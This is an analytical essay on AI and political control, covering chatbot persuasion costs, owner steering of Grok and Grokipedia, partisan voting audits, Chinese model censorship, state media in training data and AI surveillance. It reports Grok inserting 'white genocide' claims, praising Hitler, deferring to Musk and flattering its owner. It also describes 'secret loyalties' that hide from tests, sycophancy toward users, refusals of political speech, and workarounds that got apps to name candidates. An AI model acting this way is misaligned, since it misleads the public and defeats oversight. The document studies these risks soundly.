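In the model, citizens' views shift when the ruler pays to persuade them, and citizens never consider who is behind the persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested how people react when they do know. They described planned political outreach to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, varying whether it aimed to inform or persuade and whether a human or a chatbot would conduct it. In both countries, people found outreach less acceptable and trusted the organisation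 behind it less when it openly aimed to persuade. The same was true when a chatbot, rather than a human, would conduct it.

This would deter an open campaign more than a hidden one. People may also dislike a method that still works on them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. It was about as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it posed as a human.

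The model also has no press, courts or civil society, and the two elites never try to persuade the public at the same time. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study a government and an opposition leader who compete directly. Each citizen receives a noisy signal of the government's strength, which government propaganda raises and the opposition's messages lower. When the government is close to collapse, it stops spending on propaganda while the opposition keeps going. Their model concerns uprisings, so it does not apply directly to elections, but it shows how an active opponent can affect whether propaganda is worth the money.

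Lukyanov and Makhmudova also assume that citizens take these signals at face value. They defend this as a simplification that fits people overwhelmed by conflicting claims, but acknowledge that it may overstate how well propaganda works. The citizens in Egorov and Sonin's model correct for bias in what an AI tells them, but still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

An opposition needs access to good AI to counter a ruler's AI persuasion with its own. Even if both sides have that access, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that the companies that build and control the most capable systems could gain leverage over both.

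### What it costs to change a mind

Kunievsky assumes that AI makes persuasion cheaper. Experiments by Chen and colleagues allow a rough check. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations with their chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, including about five cents for running the AI. Nearly all the money went on getting people to talk, so free AI would have lowered the cost by little more than 1%.

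The researchers estimate that the chatbot costs $74 per persuaded voter, assuming each conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points. Cheaper ways of recruiting people lowered that to $48, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. But the comparison strongly favors the chatbot, because they assumed it would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. The median guess among the 12 experts they consulted was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter. AI may therefore not have made persuasion any cheaper for a campaign that has to buy attention.

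Persuading large numbers of people is harder still. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their advertisement to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Raising support from 35% to 50%, as Kunievsky's ruler does, would mean changing the minds of roughly 39 million adults.

The shift in opinion also has to last, or the ruler wastes money by preparing for next year. In the tuition experiment, support rose by about 13 points immediately, but only about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. If the ruler in the earlier example kept the same fraction of any shift, she would move support by 2.4 points instead of 4.7, and less than one point would last. Repeating the messages might maintain the shift. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short article or video can last up to a week, but that testing whether the effects of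 repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants.

Some researchers doubt that cheap content will make persuasion cheap. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with results consistent with this view.

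However, attention costs some persuaders less than others. A campaign has to pay people to start a conversation, but the owner of a popular chatbot already has users asking it questions. For that owner, or for a government that can give the owner orders, the five cents could be most of the cost.

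## How private owners can steer chatbots and platforms

The owner of a popular chatbot could slant its answers at several stages. A company first trains a model on a very large amount of text. In later training, people or other AI models rate sample answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Once the chatbot is in use, a system prompt gives it standing instructions, and many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. Owners of social media platforms have a similar power through their recommender systems.

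| Point of control | Who can change it | How fast | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The lab's researchers and the managers who direct them | Months, since it usually means training a new model | Rarely. Labs seldom publish their data, so outsiders can only test the answers |
| Ratings in later training | Whoever writes the instructions for the raters | Days to months | Mostly by testing the answers |
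| System prompt | Any employee with access to it | Minutes | Often, if the change is abrupt or the company publishes its prompts |
| Retrieved sources | Engineers who set up the search tool, and publishers who let the chatbot in or block it | Hours to days | Partly. Answers often cite pages but don't show what the search left out |
| Feed ranking | The platform's engineers | Hours to days | With difficulty, because every user sees a different feed |

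If a platform showed posts about a politician's scandal 20% less often, no single user would notice, and only the platform would have the full record. Hancock (2025), in *Tech Oligarchy Imperils Democratic Information Flows*, warns that today's tech billionaires can disrupt the supply of information democracies depend on.

Much of the public evidence about steering comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Grok may not be the most heavily steered chatbot, but outsiders can catch changes to it that they might miss in others, because it replies publicly on X, Musk's social media platform, and xAI has published its system prompts since May 2025.

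### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions. Grok then began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. According to Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, when one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly (twice since 2020), then immediately brought up farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song. Another user asked Grok to explain the Pope's message of peace in terms of the video game Fortnite, and the answer ended with the same material. Similar replies appeared in conversations about baseball and software.

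Most of these replies presented the claim as an open dispute rather than as fact, with some people seeing racial targeting and courts seeing ordinary crime. That was still misleading, because South African police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive.

Users noticed quickly and shared examples. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and also got an answer about white genocide. She explained in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus … was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) that chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the reply and that it came up far more often than intended.

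When Nolan and Smith asked Grok for an explanation, it answered that xAI had instructed it to accept the narrative as real. This was weak evidence, since chatbots can invent reasons for their own behaviour, but xAI later confirmed the main point. It said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification", getting around the normal code review and directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) noted that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, but xAI's account did not connect him with the change.

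By then the replies had stopped and someone had deleted them. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. There was reason to doubt the existing checks, because Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* links the episode to an earlier one in February that also began with a change to the system prompt.

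### Changes that matched the owner's views

In the summer of 2025, xAI openly changed Grok's politics. Musk had accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence, and he promised a fix. New York Times reporters later measured the results by asking Grok 41 political questions through its developer interface and repeating them with each of the system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

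With its May prompt, Grok declined to answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the early July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the slant came largely from the prompt.

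But the prompt gave xAI only imprecise control over Grok. According to Times figures quoted by FlowingData (2025), about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. In the same week, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI withdrew the instruction. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. xAI issued new instructions on 11 July and restored an earlier set on 15 July.

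Some changes to Grok closely followed its owner's opinions. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite theme of his.

In another case, nobody seems to have ordered the chatbot to follow its owner's views. Users found that Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shows that when he asked which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent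 analysis. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI also said the underlying model needed a fix, which suggests that the habit came from training.

In November 2025 Grok began ranking Musk above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness and above Einstein for intelligence. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which means wording questions to trick a chatbot. But The Daily Beast found that many of the questions were open-ended. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

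### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They ran each sentence through a classifier, a program that estimates how likely it is that the author supports conservatives or liberals. An article's "lean" is the average of the first probability minus the second.

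One example is the article on Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that he signed a law against most abortions, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's estimate of how likely the author is to support conservatives rises from almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence to almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democratic biographies differed little on average. For 1,022 politicians, the researchers also had a score based on votes in Congress, from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Grokipedia leaned further right than Wikipedia by roughly 0.067 + 0.227 × this score. By that formula, a conservative at 0.5 is about 0.18 further right on Grokipedia, and a liberal at −0.5 is about 0.05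 further left.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. That seems slightly generous, because a politician with a score of 0 still comes out 0.067 further right. The classifier also cannot distinguish an article that takes a politician's side from one that describes their positions in more detail.

They also looked for direct signs of the owner's interests. Musk's super PAC, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. These candidates' biographies had shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the PAC's money. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the test could have missed modest favouritism.

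Grokipedia's editing is also hard to follow from outside. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits and found that the site had not accepted or rejected any for more than three months. Many edits once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had broken the log. The site received only an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, but other companies' chatbots pass on its content. A count published in March found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

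### How slanted are the leading models?

On 21 October 2026, researchers at Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. They asked three times per race and told the models to give one name without hedging. GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

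These percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) lists 313 refusals among GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 among Grok's 1,437. The split is still wide when refusals are included, with GPT naming a Democrat in 75% of all its answers and Grok naming a Republican in 66%.

The sources Grok retrieves seem to matter a great deal. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. It is unclear whether the lean comes from what Grok finds or from what it searches for.

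The test also used the developer interface, and OpenAI objected that this is not what people see in ChatGPT. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the question. But Сизов (2026), reporting from Ukraine in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, writes that Parikh later got them to answer with simple workarounds, and that their picks largely matched the earlier ones.

A different test can reverse the ranking. Vetto, a company that evaluates AI models, had a simulated user hold political conversations of 26 to 30 messages with five models, across 54 scenarios. The earlier Grok 4.3 was the most neutral, passing 72% of the time, while GPT-5.5 passed 34%. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which tested six models, argues that such audits partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to please the person who seems to be asking.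 That would be one reason to distrust any single score.

Ordinary users get some of this flattery too. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton experiment with 160 ChatGPT users in five states, just before the midterm elections. A browser extension put each question to the user's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which weren't told the memory setting, rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small effect. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

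A slant can go against what people would expect from the owner. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented voter profiles before a Japanese election and collected 36,300 responses. Letting a model search X made its recommendations more left-leaning. According to Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, models also drew on the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classed it as ordinary news media.

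### Relying on a few assistants

80,000 Hours warns about biased AI advisers, which would work more slowly than any of the Grok episodes. If people come to depend on a few assistants to make sense of the world, small biases in favour of the companies that built them could shift what the whole public believes.

Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant whether her town should approve a new data centre. Without saying anything false, the assistant could start with the jobs and leave the electricity bills to the last line. If most of the town asks the same assistant, the company that wants the data centre benefits.

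A company could deliberately steer its chatbot. 80,000 Hours describes "secret loyalties", in which a model behaves normally in tests but quietly serves a person or small group. Outsiders with much weaker AI might be unable to detect them. Steering could also result from neglect. The clearest example so far is Grok 4, which searched for Musk's opinions and deferred to them without being told to, according to xAI. Business deals might also influence a chatbot's answers. In the Convovo test, GPT relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

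Estimates of how much people already rely on chatbots depend on what surveys ask. Pew Research Center figures show that about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). For election information in particular, the Algorithms+Elections Project cites survey estimates ranging from 8% to 40%. In another survey, 65% of Americans said they at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results.

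At those rates, a small slant would seldom decide an election. If it changed the vote of one in 50 people who consulted a chatbot (an illustrative figure), that would be 0.16% of adults at the low estimate and 0.8% at the high one. The second figure could matter in a close race. Even one in 50 may be too high, given the weak results of the eight-week experiment with stealth persuasion.

The audits so far give little direct support to the idea that assistants favour their makers. Koch and Posztos looked for bias toward Musk's candidates and found none. The Convovo and Princeton researchers asked about candidates and public affairs, so they could have missed a bias on AI regulation or on the companies themselves. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, suspects in *New 80k problem profile* that there may be an "early-ish point of no return", after which a public that can't make sense of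 events can't resist anything else either.

### What press owners could already do

Rich people have long owned newspapers and television stations and chosen editors who shared their politics. Koch and Posztos cite research that traces media slant to readers' demands and owners' choices. Both causes also apply to AI. Musk sells Grok as an alternative to what he calls "woke" rivals, so some of its users presumably want the slant.

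The main difference between chatbots and newspapers is that a chatbot's slant is harder for outsiders to see. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so a rival editor or a politician can read it and reply. A chatbot answers one person at a time, and may give the next person a different answer.

A chatbot's editorial line can also be changed faster than a newspaper's. A newspaper owner has to persuade or replace journalists, who may resign or talk to competitors, whereas one xAI employee changed Grok's replies across X in the middle of the night. And a single model can reach people far beyond its owner's products, because other companies build on it or cite its output.

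Press owners have an advantage over chatbot owners in that an experienced editor knows what the proprietor wants and how far to go. A chatbot can go further than its owner intended, as Grok did when xAI asked it to be politically incorrect and it praised Hitler.

### Would anyone notice?

People often object that steering gets caught and drives users away. Grok's record partly supports this. Users spotted the South Africa replies within a day, and in July 2025 they complained about a rightward tilt soon after the prompt changed, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI made changes in response both times.

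But people caught the South Africa instruction because it affected conversations about other subjects. If Golbeck is right that it came up more often than intended, a working version would have affected only conversations about South Africa, where a paragraph on farm attacks would not have looked out of place. It is also unclear whether an owner who gets caught loses many users, particularly if some of them like the slant.

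Less visible problems have lasted longer. A few contributors complained that Grokipedia had stopped processing edits, but DiResta and Robertson published the first detailed account more than three months after the processing stopped. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Convovo's researchers found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that the user could not see.

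Chatbots can also cite slanted sources without warning readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots. It found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026). The chatbots' owners probably did not intend this, but an owner who wanted to favour such sites could expect few readers to notice.

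Outsiders can find small slants if they have a baseline to compare the answers with. *Don't Change My View*, for example, uses Grok 4's published system prompt as the neutral baseline in a 2025 test for ideological steering. A single user has no such baseline. The Princeton researchers needed four answers to every question and two judges to detect a shift of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

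## How governments use AI to control information and dissent

Many autocrats today rely less on terror than on a good reputation. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, describe rulers who hold elections, tolerate some opposition and mostly avoid mass violence, while making sure the public thinks they govern well. Their examples include Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. Of the dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s.

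Guriev and Treisman call this informational autocracy. In their theory, a ruler may be competent or incompetent, and only a well-informed minority can tell which. Everyone else judges from living standards, state propaganda and whatever the informed minority manages to tell them. If the public decides the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. To prevent that, he can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off informed people, and police (Guriev and Treisman, 2020, *A theory of informational autocracy*). But this leaves less money for living standards, which also affect his reputation.

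Censorship works best when people don't know about it. Suppose citizens think there is a 50% chance that their president is competent, and that a free press would have an 80% chance of exposing an incompetent one within a year. If a year passes without an exposé and they believe the press is free, they should raise their estimate to 83%, which is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). If they know that censors would have stopped any such story, their estimate should stay at 50%.

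Polling fits this account. Guriev and Treisman found in Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017 that, in countries with heavily censored media, people with university degrees were up to 8 percentage points less likely than others to think the media were free. The gap disappeared in countries with a free press.

AI lowers the cost of some methods of control more than others. It makes propaganda very cheap to write, but a government may still have to spend a lot to get people to read or believe it. It can make censorship cheaper and harder to notice, because a chatbot that avoids a subject still gives the user some kind of reply. It also reduces the number of police needed to watch people. It probably helps least with buying off informed people, who still want money or good jobs, and it could make their silence less valuable by helping ordinary citizens find things out.

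### Censorship inside Chinese models

China makes AI companies responsible for censoring their own products. Under 2023 rules, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

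In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, including questions about protests, dissidents and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

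Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. A false biography may mislead people more than a refusal, because people who are refused an answer can at least suspect that something is being hidden.

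Pan and Xu found evidence against two other explanations for these results. The models refused less often in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so bias absorbed from Chinese text alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also mostly closed on 30 less sensitive questions, where technically weaker models should still have done badly. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four, but its academic origins could also explain that. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study cannot prove that the rules caused the censorship.

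Newer models vary a great deal. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts in English. Some posts had to state harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. Others had to make well-documented claims that embarrass the Chinese government, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. The table gives the share of responses that kept the claim intact.

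| Model | Developer's country | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol also dropped, by 18 points, so general caution about contentious subjects may explain part of the drop in the Chinese models, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 55 to 78 points. GLM 5.2 is the exception among the Chinese models. The researchers reached it through a service that offers many companies' models, and it may behave differently in products for Chinese users.

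Some of Kimi's censorship happens outside the model. Its developer, Moonshot, used a filter that blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer. Anyone who runs the model on their own servers avoids that filter, but not the censorship the model learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and carries over to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's answers. A foreign company that builds a product on such a model could import Chinese censorship unintentionally.

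### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots it cannot regulate. Developers take much of their training text from the web, where state media often publish for free while many independent newspapers charge. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the effect through six studies in *State media control influences large language models*.

Researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had either scripted or selected for an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for long overlapping passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came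 from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would miss most of the material.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media and asked for the next ten. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen the material in training.

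To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripted articles' effect did not come only from their language or topics. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

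The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in two languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers, and had nine assistants judge each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance. When an AI model did the judging, the figure for China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked produced similar results.

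The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more using its own language instead of English tended to produce answers that favoured its government. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the researchers later repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and found the same pattern.

These studies compare chatbots' answers across languages and don't measure how accurate the answers are. A chatbot's answer in Vietnamese may be more favorable to Vietnam's government than its English answer and still be critical. The retraining experiment is the best evidence of cause, but nobody outside the labs knows how closely it resembles the way commercial models are made. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so the effect in Chinese mainly reaches Chinese speakers who live outside China.

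Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but their findings give governments a reason to try it deliberately. Russia may already have done so. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024, and Quelle and colleagues note that some researchers suspect it of trying to contaminate AI training data. Governments can also use other countries' models to write the material. When Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, the share of responses that passed on the claim ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. The researchers did not test whether the posts would persuade anyone.

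Some Western models also seem prone to refusing requests to criticise repressive governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, from an address in Australia, to write flyers and poems criticising various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing.

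The board could not determine the cause. When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, so the cause was not simply a bias toward autocrats. They often discouraged protest against the repressive governments by citing legal or physical danger, which is sensible advice for someone in Riyadh but makes little sense as a reason to refuse a request for a flyer from someone in Sydney.

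### Surveillance and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of AI and protest, combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more, so repression helped develop the facial recognition industry.

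That is evidence that surveillance can suppress protest, but not that it makes people content. The unrest data come from news reports, so officials who tightened their control of local news could also have lowered the number of incidents recorded. And the study is about facial-recognition cameras, a much narrower technology than today's language models.

Newer systems can also interpret what people write. In 2025 the Chinese internet regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, and Pan and Xu quote its report that companies had improved their "semantic recognition models" to block politically sensitive material more accurately. Such systems can catch sarcasm or a new nickname for a leader that a list of banned words would miss.

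AI could make surveillance much cheaper. Page (2026) points out in *AI and democracy* that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or one for every 60 or so inhabitants. An AI system could in principle watch each citizen individually. As a rough guide to the cost, Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per chatbot conversation in their persuasion experiment. At that price, having AI process one conversation a day for each of 16 million people would cost about $290 million a year, or roughly $3,200 for each Stasi employee, far below a salary in any rich country.

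Governments that use software to find dissidents still need people to act on the results. If the software checks a million people, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government, and classifies 99% of each group correctly, it will flag 990 organisers and 9,990 other people. About nine in ten of those flagged will be innocent. Investigating them all would take up much of the work the software saves. A dictator might skip the investigations, since punishing some innocent people also frightens the rest.

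### Elected governments

Elected governments also use AI to monitor speech, often starting with people who cannot vote. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. A student whom the software wrongly flags cannot vote to punish the officials responsible. Citizens who know such students may also become more careful about what they post.

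Governments can also pressure AI companies. The "anti woke AI" executive order aimed to change what chatbots tell people. A more serious clash in 2026 was over how the US military could use a model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

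President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, retaliated on 27 February and 3 March. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

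The courts have disagreed about how to respond:

- In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported.
- In April, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to pause a separate designation under a different law, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
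- On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI, Fortune (2026) reported, and she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".
- In early September, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Observers expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling.

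Anthropic won the main ruling, but Lin's decision does not require the military to buy Claude. By June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Losing the Pentagon did not cripple a company of Anthropic's size, but a smaller company that depended on government contracts might have given in.

A democratic argument for the department's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but cannot remove Anthropic's founders, so it is odd for a private company to decide what an elected government may lawfully do. But voters can only punish surveillance they know about, and much of it is secret. Laws written when analysts had to read files one at a time may also permit practices that become far more intrusive when software can search everyone's files at once. Congress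 could settle the question by writing the limits into law, which would leave less for the company or the department to decide.

The dispute also shows how the American and Chinese systems differ. A Chinese company needs the regulator's approval before it launches a chatbot, whereas Anthropic could refuse the government's terms, sue and win a ruling. But the administration imposed its penalties before it had to defend them in court. Other AI companies could decide it is safer not to argue, and outsiders might never learn what they agreed to.

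### Does AI keep autocrats in power?

AI gives autocrats better tools, but it may also leave them worse informed. People who think the state is listening hide their opinions, and local officials hide their failures. Guriev and Treisman cite earlier research arguing that the censorship a ruler needs to prevent protest also deprives him of useful information. A model trained on posts by frightened people could rate a province as content even when it is about to riot.

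This weakness affects some kinds of surveillance more than others. A camera can identify a protester even if all her posts have been loyal. AI may therefore help a government more with breaking up protests than with understanding what caused them, and a government that can reliably break them up may feel little need to understand them.

Bad economic performance is also hard to hide. People know when they have lost their jobs without reading a newspaper or asking a chatbot, although a government can still blame foreign enemies, as Russia's has done with some success. In Guriev and Treisman's theory, growth is also risky for the government because it produces more educated people, who cost more to silence or buy off. Taiwan moved from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then to democracy as it grew richer. AI could upset this pattern if economies come to need fewer educated workers.

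Dependence on foreign chips is a weaker safeguard. It limits China's ability to train the most advanced models, but surveillance takes far less computing power, and Chinese cities bought the facial recognition in Beraja and colleagues' study years before the current chip shortage. Poorer autocracies that have to import whole systems are more vulnerable, since a supplier could cut them off or spy on them.

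Citizens can use AI as well. Page describes an experiment with around 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones about as much as ordinary web searches did. In 2016, activists in Brazil built Rosie, a program that checks politicians' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. But Rosie needs access to expense records, and activists who publish its findings need to be safe from arrest. Page thinks citizens will benefit only if AI companies have limited power to slant their models' answers.

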